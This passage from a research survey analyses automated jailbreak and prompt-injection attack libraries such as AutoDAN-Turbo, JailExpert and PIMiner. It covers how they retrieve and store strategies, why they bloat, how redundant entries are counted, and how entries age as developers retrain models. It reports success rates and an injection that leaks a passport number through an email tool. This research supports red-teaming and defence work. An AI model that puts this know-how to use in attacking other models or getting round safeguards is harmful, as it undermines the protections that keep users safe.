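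*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents that had the skills needed for each task, along with up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills increased the average run time by only 11%, from 15.3 to 17.0 minutes, but quadrupled the average input, from 485,000 to 1.95 million tokens. It also lowered the agents' success rate.

This undermines the main advantage that Francis and Ram found in case-based systems. When a list of descriptions stays in the model's context (the text it can take into account when it writes), the agent has to process the list at every step, as PRODIGY did with its rules. An agent can regain the advantage by selecting a few skills before it starts and leaving out the rest. When Liu, Chen and Zhang had a model do this with 1,000 irrelevant skills, total use fell from 1.97 million tokens to 547,000, including those used for the selection.

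In Francis and Ram's analysis, a larger memory slows retrieval, but the system still retrieves an appropriate case. For a language model, a longer list also makes a bad choice more likely.

Published figures conflict on how quickly selection accuracy falls as a skill library grows. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li) plots accuracy at 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. It attributes these figures to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, a 2026 paper by Xiaoxiao Li, but the paper itself reports a much steeper fall, from above 90% with up to 20 skills to about 20% with 200. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same measurements, so neither is a safe basis for predicting a particular library's accuracy. Xiaoxiao Li's results also come from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, models from 2024, and are now mainly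 of historical interest.

Xiaoxiao Li describes the decline as a phase transition, with accuracy stable up to a critical size and then dropping sharply. The curve fitted to the data looks more gradual than that. It has the form

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, and κ is the size at which accuracy has halved. The estimates of κ were 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. At 50 skills, well below either figure, the fitted accuracy has already fallen to about 70%.

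Other experiments also found an early decline, so adding skills probably hurts performance even when a library is small. *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems* tested 15 frontier models with 1,141 real skills and found that accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the library doubled in size. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of skills from one to 30 and found that most of the drop had occurred by ten.

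Selection accuracy depends on how similar the skills in a library are, as well as how many there are. In one of Xiaoxiao Li's tests, selection was perfect with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower when the 20 consisted of ten skills and a close competitor for each. In libraries of 60 or more skills, sorting them into groups and choosing a group before a skill raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

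Attack libraries may be especially prone to this kind of confusion, because an attacker can easily rediscover a strategy and store it under a new name. They may also contain an equivalent of the "black-hole skills" in the scaling study, which are so general that models choose them for tasks they do not fit. If an attack system keeps choosing one very general entry, that entry will be credited with successes on many models, including some the attacker could have achieved without it.

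### Agents that stop opening their skills

The *Lost in Implicit Routing* experiment used 82 tasks and three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5). A program checked the finished work. The success rate is the chance of at least one success in three runs.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened | Runs in which the agent opened no skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
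| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The agents' more common mistake was to open no skill at all, although the right ones were still available. They rarely opened a wrong one. When the researchers gave the same models the full list and asked them only to select skills, the models found 73.9% of the needed ones. They could evidently recognise the skills, but often failed to do so while also working on the task. Han and colleagues likewise found that agents mostly failed to use any skill and seldom chose a wrong one.

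The meaning of the irrelevant skills' descriptions caused the failure, not the extra length they added to the list. On a subset of ten tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the details of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% they opened with no irrelevant skills. The common assumption that a model with a large enough context window can handle a large library therefore looks doubtful.

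Without any skills, the three models solved about 29% of the tasks. The skills therefore added 22 percentage points when they were the only ones installed and 9 points when 1,000 others were installed alongside them. In Minton's terms, the 1,000 extra skills had negative utility, although the library as a whole was still useful.

Success rates may not reveal this kind of failure if the model is strong enough to solve the tasks without the skills. On 37 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% with no irrelevant skills and 62.2% with 1,000, but the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A strong attacker model could likewise break model B without using the strategies learned on model A.

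Researchers disagree about why larger libraries make agents worse. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* attributes most of the loss to agents choosing the wrong skills more often, and describes the effect of the longer context as indistinguishable from zero. A critical review, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), gives the loss as 21 points in success rate when the library grew to 202 skills. Worse selection accounted for 14 of those points (95% interval 6 to 26) and the longer context for 7 (−13 to 25). The interval for context is too wide to rule out a large effect.

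The 21-point drop is also not typical. The experiment covered only 38 combinations of task and model, chosen because every skill written for the task had helped by at least four points. These combinations had the most to lose, and some of their original gains may have been luck. The kind of skills added could explain part of the disagreement about causes. Liu, Chen and Zhang excluded duplicates of the needed skills, so their agents had few plausible wrong choices. In a library with many similar skills, choosing the wrong one may be the more common mistake.

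Many skills may not be worth including even in a small library. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 software engineering skills and found that 92 had no detectable effect on the agent's work, four improved it and two made it worse. A skill with no benefit still takes up context, so its utility is negative by Minton's measure. Yubo Li's survey describes an agent whose library grew 4.5 times as large when researchers turned off its routine pruning and merging. The share of entries in use fell from 71% to 8%, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

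### Learning which case to retrieve

Most of the keys discussed so far depend mainly on similarity. An alternative is to learn from experience which entries help. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a research agent that answers questions using the web and other tools. Each case in the agent's memory contains a situation, the agent's action and the reward it received, and the memory includes failures as well as successes. Zhou and colleagues cite Francis and Ram, and argue that most agent memories risk swamping because they keep adding cases without selecting among them.

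*Memento* treats retrieval as a choice that can itself be good or bad. For each stored case c, it estimates a value Q, the reward the agent can expect if it uses c in the current situation. The estimate is a weighted average of the results of using c in the past, and a small trained network gives more weight to situations that resemble the present one. The agent then picks a case at random, with

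probability of choosing c ∝ exp(Q / α)

The constant α controls how strongly the agent favors higher-valued cases. If two cases have values of 0.8 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one about 20 times as often when α is 0.1, but only 1.35 times as often when α is 1. Training changes only the retrieval policy, and the language model that adapts the case stays fixed.

In *Memento*, case memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 points on tasks outside the range the agent had learned from, which suggests that past cases can help with unfamiliar problems. This gain comes from having the memory at all, so it doesn't show how much learned retrieval contributes. In the method's formal definition, the agent keeps every new case, so *Memento* deals with growth by choosing better which cases to retrieve, not by storing fewer.

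JailExpert's success and failure counts are a simpler version of the same idea. A full version could help an attack system reach useful entries sooner, but it would complicate the study of shared weaknesses. A policy trained on model A learns to retrieve what works on A. When testers move it to model B, it will try A's best entries first and may run out of attempts before reaching entries that failed on A but would work on B. The results would then exaggerate how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. Raising α would reduce this bias but lead to more failed attempts.

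### How far this applies to attack libraries

*Agent Against Agent* provides the most direct evidence on how much of an attack library the attacker needs to see. It tested PIMiner with and without its router, using a fixed library and four unfamiliar targets. The router shortened the attacker's average input by 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate fell by 1.2 points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet. With 21 test tasks per target, these changes amount to about one and six attacks out of 84, so both could easily be due to chance.

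The design fits what Francis and Ram recommended. The router runs once per task, while the attacker may reread the selected strategies in each of its ten tries, so any text the router removes saves up to ten readings. The router also has its own context and only one job, like the models that selected skills successfully when they did not also have to carry out the task. However, the reported savings cover only the attacker's input, and a full account would subtract what the router reads.

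This result shows that the attacker could do without much of the library on any one task, but the library's size stayed the same, so the effect of growth remains untested. The ideal test would add increasing numbers of irrelevant or near-duplicate entries to one attack library while keeping the attacker, targets, requests and number of tries constant. None of the experiments described so far did this, so the expectation that attack libraries become bloated rests on analogy with control rules, case libraries and skills.

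Some evidence suggests that larger libraries can work better. JailExpert did better with entries from all four of its source methods than with entries from any one of them, on every model in that comparison. The combined library was also more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows no sign that growing to a few hundred entries hurt performance. AutoDAN-Turbo's libraries of 21 and 56 strategies gave similar results, although they came from different models and differed in content.

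Growth probably harms attack libraries less than skill libraries. Several strategies may break the same model, whereas a task that needs a particular skill may be very hard without it. Attackers also usually get more than one try. Many attack systems retrieve a fixed number of entries by comparing vectors, so a bigger library does not lengthen the attacker's context.

Vector retrieval still gets worse as a library grows. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, a retriever that returned the five closest skills found 90% of the needed ones when there were 100 irrelevant skills, 74% when there were 1,000 and 62% when there were 10,000. Most of the attack libraries described here have fewer than a few hundred entries, so retrieval probably still works fairly well for them. It may work less well for libraries that collect attacks on many models for years.

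Library growth is likely to distort conclusions about shared weaknesses before it noticeably lowers success rates. Suppose a library starts with 30 entries from model A and later gains 300 from other models. If one of the newer entries succeeds against model B, the system stops without trying A's entries. The success rate on B may be excellent, but the record will contain almost no evidence about whether A and B share a weakness. Testing A's 30 entries on B separately would provide that evidence, provided the builders recorded where each entry came from.

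## Redundant entries and the number of distinct weaknesses

A library of 35 attack strategies may exploit far fewer than 35 weaknesses, because several strategies can succeed for the same reason. AutoDAN-Turbo's results come from old models, but they illustrate how little a longer list can add. When Liu and colleagues let its library of 21 strategies keep learning from new targets, six of the seven attackers added to it, and it grew to between 23 and 35 strategies. On average, the library gained about eight strategies and the attack success rate rose by two points. The largest rise, 4.9 points, came with four new strategies, while adding 14 strategies came with a rise of 2.6 points. Across the 42 combinations of attacker and target, the number of strategies added had almost no correlation with the improvement.

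The new strategies may have repeated the old ones. They may also have been ineffective, or the system may seldom have retrieved them, so the small gains don't prove that the additions were redundant.

### What counts as a new strategy

AutoDAN-Turbo relies on its summariser model to avoid duplicates. The summariser receives the names and definitions of the stored strategies, but not the example attacks, and is instructed to return an existing strategy if a new attack uses the same one. If an attack mixes several strategies, the summariser can describe the mixture as a single strategy. For example, one published entry combines testimony from experts with testimony from ordinary users, although the summariser's list of known techniques has a separate name for each.

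The count therefore depends on the summariser's judgement. Liu and colleagues asked five people to choose the strategy that best described each of 20 attacks. The people's choices agreed with Gemma-7B's at 0.81 and with Llama-2-70B's at 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement would only mean that the descriptions fit the attacks, and two attacks with different, accurate descriptions can still exploit the same flaw.

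A library can also contain too few strategies to represent a model's weaknesses. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues waited until AutoDAN-Turbo had made 3,000 attempts without finding a new strategy, then gave it seven strategies from published papers. With Gemma-7B attacking Llama-2-7B, the library grew from 73 strategies to 86, and the success rate rose from 36.6% to 40.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to new combinations of the old and added strategies. The library had evidently stopped growing because the attacker could not come up with new strategies, even though the target had more weaknesses to find.

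### Coverage and reachability

Researchers in case-based reasoning needed to know which cases were redundant so that they could delete them safely. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, define the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can be used to solve. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list every future problem, they use the problems in the library as a sample. For a case c,

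- Coverage(c) = the stored cases whose problems c can solve
- Reachable(c) = the stored cases that can solve c's problem

Both sets include c itself. Smyth and Keane use them to divide cases into four types by how much each contributes to competence, the range of problems the system can solve.

| Type of case | Definition | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem | Competence falls |
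| Spanning | It links areas that other cases cover independently | None, unless the system has lost one of those other cases |
| Support | It belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage | None, as long as one member of the group remains |
| Auxiliary | Another case that can solve its problem covers everything it covers, and more | The system may become slower |

Footprint deletion removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases and finally pivotal cases. A second version uses Minton's utility formula to choose between cases of the same type.

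Smyth and Keane tested both versions of footprint deletion on a program that valued houses. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. It stored new cases as it worked, and once it had 75 it had to delete one before adding another. Both versions kept competence at 100%. Deleting cases at random left it at 86%, and deleting those with the lowest utility left it at 80%. Deleting by utility probably did worse than deleting at random because a case that the program seldom uses has low utility, even if it is the only one that can solve a certain problem.

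Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, 5 were auxiliary and 25 were support cases in seven groups. The program could therefore have kept its full competence with just the 20 pivotal cases and one support case from each group, or 27 in total. A similar analysis of an attack library would be more informative than a count of its entries, although it would still count the attacks needed rather than the flaws they exploit.

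The method assumes that the stored cases represent future problems. Wilson and Leake (2001) point out in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* that it also assumes that problems are evenly spread and that a deleted case cannot be recovered from another source. Attack libraries often have another source, because a capable attacker model can reinvent a lost strategy. The assumption about future problems is riskier for them, because an entry that is redundant on every model tested so far may be the only one that works on the next.

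Deleting a redundant attack also deletes the record of which models and requests it worked on, which is what a study of shared weaknesses needs most. *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* (Schack, 2023) describes later methods that remove parts of a case instead of the whole. The builder of an attack library could likewise discard the attack's text but keep the record.

### Attackers that can start from scratch

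Deleting a pivotal case did so much harm because the house valuation program had no other way to solve a problem. Smyth and Keane contrast such systems with PRODIGY, the planning program that Minton studied. PRODIGY could always solve problems from first principles, so deleting one of its learned rules could make it slower but not less competent.

Attack systems fall between the two. JailExpert is close to the house valuation program because it applies stored patterns and does not invent strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo is closer to PRODIGY. If its library is empty or the retrieved strategies look ineffective, it prompts the attacker model to devise its own approach. The attacker in *ASTRA* likewise kept most of its success rate without a library.

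However, an attacker without a library may never succeed on some requests, no matter how long it searches. Liu and colleagues compared AutoDAN-Turbo, while it was still learning, with PAIR and TAP, which have no library. With 25 queries per request, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3% of requests to Llama-2-7B, and they did no better with 125. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 24.3% to 36.6% with the same increase in queries. The three methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that a library can help an attacker succeed on a wider range of requests, as well as save time.

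Whether an entry adds competence or only speed also depends on the number of tries allowed. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, distinguish what a system could solve with unlimited effort from what it can solve within a fixed number of adaptation steps. Suppose each try at a request succeeds 50% of the time with a certain entry and 5% of the time without it. With ten tries, deleting the entry lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 99.9% to 40%. With 100 tries, the chance stays above 99% even without the entry. The same entry is important with ten tries and redundant with 100, against the same target.

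### Coverage across models

Coverage can also apply to attack libraries if each pair of model and request counts as a separate problem. In the following invented example, a tester tries five entries on models A, B and C with two requests, and A1 means request 1 on model A.

| Entry | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
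| 3 | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

Entries 1 and 4 together cover all six combinations. So do entries 3, 4 and 5, and removing any one of those three would leave a gap. A tester who deletes redundant entries one at a time will end up with two or three entries, depending on whether entry 1 is among the first deleted. Neither number is a count of weaknesses, because entry 1 might combine two techniques that exploit different flaws, and entries 3 and 5 might exploit the same flaw on different requests.

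Always choosing the smallest possible set would fix the number of entries but not which ones are kept. Leake and Wilson give an example in which two different pairs of cases have the same coverage. They also tested three methods of removing redundant cases from a library of 1,000 routes through simulated cities. With the same limit on adaptation, the methods kept 204, 262 and 284 cases on average. Allowing more adaptation reduced the number of cases needed, just as allowing more tries would make more of an attack library look redundant.

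In the invented example, entry 4 is pivotal because nothing else works on C2. It is essential to the library's competence but specific to one model, so it is not evidence of a shared weakness. Entries 2, 3 and 5 are redundant, but they are more useful for comparing models because they help show that, on each request, exactly the same entries work on A and B, while the pattern for C is different. If the tester kept only entries 1 and 4, the evidence that A and B are similar would come from a single entry.

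### Grouping attacks by wording

The simplest way to shorten a long list of strategies is to group attacks that look alike. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) instead uses fixed rules to classify attacks by how they work. Fixed rules make the sorting more consistent, but the number of groups still depends on how finely a scheme's designers divide the attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected more than 440,000 attack instructions from 20 public datasets. They covered attacks that override the instructions of an application or its user, and proposed six classes based on how an attack influences the model, such as by faking its source or giving the model a reason to comply. Most attacks in the sample they labelled combined several techniques, so giving each attack a single label would leave out part of what makes it work.

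Damianakis and Psounis then checked whether a program could find the six classes without seeing the labels. They instructed a text-embedding model to represent how each attack was constructed, and the resulting clusters' agreement with the classes was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Agreement was clearly lower without that instruction, since ordinary embeddings mostly capture an attack's topic. The clusters show that the classes correspond to real patterns in the text, but the researchers do not claim that the target models represent attacks in the same way.

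The size of a group is even weaker evidence of how many weaknesses a model has. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), people sorted the conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of jailbreak. Impersonation and fictional scenarios accounted for 51% of the conversations, but this partly reflects what the participants chose to try. Some participants also succeeded by simply asking, without any technique.

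### Grouping attacks by their effect inside the model

Attacks with different wording may have the same effect on a model's internal representations. Ball and colleagues tried 25 types of jailbreak on four older models. For each model, they then took about a dozen of the most effective types and measured how these changed its representations of harmful requests. The changes clustered by type of jailbreak, and in some models similar types lay close together. This suggests many separate groups, but their next experiment suggests the opposite.

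For each effective type of jailbreak, researchers calculated the average change it caused in the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Subtracting any one type's change reduced the average success rate from 100% to less than 14%. Subtracting a random change of the same size reduced it only to between 57% and 71%, sometimes by making the replies incoherent. Jailbreaks that form separate clusters therefore seem to have an important component in common. But a subtraction that made the model refuse almost everything would also stop every type of jailbreak, so the result supports a shared mechanism only to the extent that the model still answers harmless requests.

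Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 attack methods, and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal representations whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on all five models when the training data included every method. When the researchers left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy often fell below chance. The predictions carried over fairly well only on a Mistral model with little safety training.

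A classifier can also fail on a new method because it has learned to recognise the methods in its training data and how often each one works. This could happen even if all the methods exploited the same flaw. Kirch and colleagues showed that altering a model's representations in the directions their classifiers indicated could make the model more or less compliant, so the features affect behaviour. This does not establish that each attack method depends on a different feature.

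The two studies may both be partly right. Attacks could affect a model in different ways early on but all weaken the same later step that leads to refusal. Ball and colleagues' correction would then work against many types of attack, while a classifier trained on the early differences would fail on a new type. Whether the attacks exploit one weakness or several depends on which step a developer wants to repair.

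### Grouping attacks by the repair that stops them

Grouping attacks by which repairs stop them best supports a claim about causes, because it involves changing the model and observing the result. Damianakis and Psounis link each of their six classes to a defence, so testers can check the prediction that a defence aimed at one class will stop attacks in that class much more often than attacks in the other five.

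The defence must be narrow, since one that makes a model more cautious in general will also stop unrelated attacks. Even a narrow defence can mislead if the model learns only to recognise the form of an attack. Maple and colleagues found that three of their eight models gave unsafe answers less often to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly. One possible explanation they suggest is that the models refused because of the jailbreak's form, not the harmful content. Grouping attacks by such a defence would again group them by wording. A tester can check for this by putting harmless requests into the same form and seeing whether the model still answers them.

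Suppose the developers of models A, B and C in the invented example all make the same narrow repair, and their models still answer harmless requests. Afterwards, every attack on A1 and B1 fails, but the attacks on A2, B2 and C1 still work. This is good evidence that A and B shared a weakness, and that entries 1, 2 and 5 all exploited it. Entry 1 probably also exploits another weakness, since it still works on A2 and B2. Its success on C1 may have a different cause, or the repair may have been less effective on C. If a second repair, made to the original models, stopped the attacks on A2 and B2 but not those on A1 and B1, the case for two separate weaknesses would be much stronger.

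## How libraries lose value as models change

Developers update their models, add new filters and train the models on attacks that have worked, so a library entry that succeeds now may fail within months. A tester cannot tell from the failure alone whether the developer removed a weakness or only blocked one way of reaching it. Knowing which part of the entry stopped working helps.

### Four things that age

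A typical library stores the exact prompt that worked, the strategy behind it, an index that determines when to use it, and a record of how often it has succeeded. Each can go out of date separately.

| What ages | After a model update | After a new filter | After training on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Fails if it relied on small details of the old model | Fails if it looks like the attacks the filter learned from | Usually the first thing to fail |
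| Strategy | Often survives, and may even suit a more capable model | Survives if the attacker can express it differently | Fails if the training generalises |
| Index | Picks poor matches if the model refuses in new ways | Loses the model's reply as a clue | Favours old successes, which the developer may have trained against |
| Recorded score | Describes the old model | Describes the model without the filter | Is probably too high |

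*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of two models that are now old, found that prompts and strategies held up very differently on the newer model. The study's 1,799 test prompts contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then ran three attack methods from scratch against each model, trying to make it leak a passport number through an email or calendar tool.

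| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of random tokens. The researchers say that without these fresh attacks they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 was. The 18% and 94.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the old prompts covered more tools and more kinds of private data. TAP has no library, but writing new text from a stored strategy is closer to what TAP does than replaying a prompt is, so strategies probably outlast prompts in most libraries.

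Some filters block entries by their form, such as a defence in the Gemini study that flagged improbable sequences of words. When this filter was set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the researchers expected the filter to be useful only against random strings. They also compared old attacks with new ones optimised against each defence. The new attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and method. The old attacks did better in the other eight, so an old entry can expose a weakness that a new search misses. The new attacks may have done worse in those cases because a defended model gives an attacker less useful feedback.

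Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how filters go out of date, using jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. It still caught the rest, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled the earlier ones. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. A stored prompt would have little chance against a filter retrained this way. However, people wrote all these jailbreaks by hand, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector. An attacker model that rewrites an entry until it gets through would be a harder test.

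An index can fail even if every entry still works. If a filter replaces a model's refusals with a standard notice, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo will keep retrieving the same strategies. Success counts such as JailExpert's change slowly. An entry with 90 successes in 100 attempts would have to fail 80 times in a row before its success rate fell to 50%. Until then, the system might keep choosing it over entries that now work better.

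### Success and lift can move in opposite directions

A library can remain as useful as before even if its success rate falls. To check whether it has, a tester could run the same attacker with and without the library, both before and after a developer updates the model.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the library | 60% | 30% |
| Success without the library | 50% | 10% |
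| Library lift | 10 points | 20 points |

After the update, attacks that use the library succeed half as often, but the library adds twice as many successes. Assuming that the library never spoils an attack that would have worked without it, the attacker working alone failed on 50 of every 100 requests before the update, and the library rescued 10 of those, or 20%. Afterwards, the attacker alone failed on 90 and the library rescued 20, or 22%. The entries are therefore about as good at rescuing failed attacks as they were before. The library adds more because the update mostly stopped attacks that had worked without it, which left more failures to rescue.

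Upgrading the attacker model can raise the success rate while reducing the library's lift. A newer model may have learned about the library's strategies from published papers. If it succeeds on 68% of requests alone and 70% with the library, the lift is only two points, and the library has lost most of its value even though the target has not changed.

A tester who wants to know how entries age should therefore repeat the no-library condition at every retest. The reruns of published attacks described next measure success rates, so they reveal more about how targets have changed than about how entries age.

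### Published attacks on newer models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, including JailExpert. They first tested each attack using the model and settings from its original paper. The average success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published average, but individual attacks differed from their published rates by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. The average success rate is slightly inflated because the researchers reworked attacks that fell well short of the published rate but not those that exceeded it.

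They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Average success was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that the researchers had matched was for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which gave the attacks some advantage on those models. This cannot explain the whole decline, since the attacks did even better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

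The attacks also varied widely around the 29.5% average. Six never worked on GPT-5.1, while one succeeded 94% of the time. A library's average score could therefore fall by more than half while its best attack remained almost as dangerous as before.

A model's release date does not reliably predict which attacks will work. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120B a few months before GPT-5.1, yet the 30 attacks had an average success rate of only 9.1% on it. Half of them failed completely, although one succeeded 82% of the time. Attacks that put a request into a structured format, such as code, averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120B. An index that recommended such attacks for OpenAI's 2025 models in general would be wrong about gpt-oss-120B.

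Indexing a library by broad type of attack can also be misleading. On GPT-4, methods that revise an attack after each reply averaged 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for methods that draw many samples and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, to 26.8% and 50.9%. One unusually successful method, rather than a general change in the model, seems to explain the reversal. Two of the five sampling attacks were variants of that method and scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1, while the other three averaged about 24%.

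In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a largely different set of 30 published attacks on more recent models. Their system turns each paper into a written procedure, which OpenAI's Codex uses to write new attacks. Because the wording is always new, this tests whether the strategies themselves have aged. Over 4,800 tests per model, the success rates were 90.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. Published strategies still work nearly every time on one recent model, so age alone does not make them fail.

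The two studies used different attacks and judges, so OpenAI may have made progress between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 even though the rates on both were about 30%. *Paper2Skill* also wrote all of an attacker's messages in advance, which puts methods that normally adapt to the target's replies at a disadvantage.

Another experiment in the paper comes close to measuring lift, though on the older GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues built procedures from different parts of nine papers and made 180 attacks with each version. Attacks succeeded 60.6% of the time when the procedures were built from excerpts spread across a paper, compared with 32.2% when they were built from a single paragraph of background. A background paragraph may still contain useful hints, but the attacker seems able to achieve about half of its success with little information about the method.

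Recorded scores can be unreliable even if the target never changes. Wu and colleagues ran six of their rebuilt attacks on the older models used in the original papers. The average success rate was 72.7%, close to the published 72.9%, but the differences for individual attacks ranged from −34 to +37.5 points and averaged about 17 points in size. They ran each attack only once, and the samples and judging differed from the original studies. A 15-point drop from an old score to a new one is therefore weak evidence that a strategy has become less effective.

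Missing details can also make an entry look obsolete. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions rebuilt from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% for the paper-only versions and 86.3% for those that also used the code. If a library keeps only a summary of each strategy, a later attacker may fail because the summary left something out.

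*JailMeter* reduces one source of error by applying a single judge to 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a family. Some attacks also scored much lower than in their original papers. The original scores were too high because these attacks had rewritten the request into something less harmful and the original judges had not detected the change. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated attack, so an update that makes a model more capable could make a failed entry work again.

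*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) provides the most recent comparison. It introduced a new jailbreak and tested it in May 2026. After telling the developers about the attack, the researchers repeated part of the test on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older attacks failed on all 50 requests in one set. The new attack was much weaker than on the earlier models but still worked on some requests. A safeguard blocked some attacks before they reached the model, so we can't infer from those failures whether the model itself had improved.

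### Training on attacks that worked

OpenAI now uses attacks on a large scale to improve its models. It says that its internal red-teaming models generate attacks while a new model is still in training, and that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks reported after release. Developers can therefore also use a public attack library as a list of weaknesses to fix.

The most detailed evidence of what this training achieves comes from GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from its training run on GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with GPT-Red's help, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was only four months older, on a benchmark of attempts to override instructions in chat.

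Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 had merely learned to recognise particular attacks by keeping some material out of its training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

| Attacks used in the test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
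|---|---|---|
| Held-out GPT-Red attacks | Stronger attacks, other datasets or coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% in each test and up to 89% |
| Newly written GPT-Red attacks | The text and the competition scenarios | Succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Human attacks from the competition | The attackers and the scenarios | Resisted all of them |

The defence also works against attacks that were not in the training data. The improvement was especially large for a difficult class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats an outsider's instruction as its own plan. The share of these attacks resisted in chat rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

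It is less certain how far the defence extends beyond GPT-Red. GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist its style. The human-written attacks don't share that style, but they were old prompts that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6. A different adaptive attacker would be a better test. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, resisted the original version of Shade in most coding scenarios but not a version with more training.

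GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on attacks. Wallace and colleagues support the causal claim with controlled experiments on a smaller GPT-5 model. They trained it against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks on the model, and one that learned alongside the model. The model's resistance on separate tests improved fastest and ended highest with the attacker that kept learning. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and more complex ones appeared after the model had learned to resist the simple ones. A fixed library cannot adapt to a model's defenses in this way.

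*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* starts with something closer to an attack library, a set of strategies extracted by GPT-4o from published jailbreak papers. The researchers gave these strategies to an attacker, then trained it against a defender. After one round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one specially hardened model and 57% against another that it had not trained on. Known strategies can evidently be a good starting point for attacking models that already have defences, at least when the attacker can develop them further.

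### When one fix stops many entries

If a developer trains a model to resist some of the attacks in a library and others also become less effective, the two groups probably relied on a common weakness. The training didn't include the second group, so it must have changed something those attacks also depended on.

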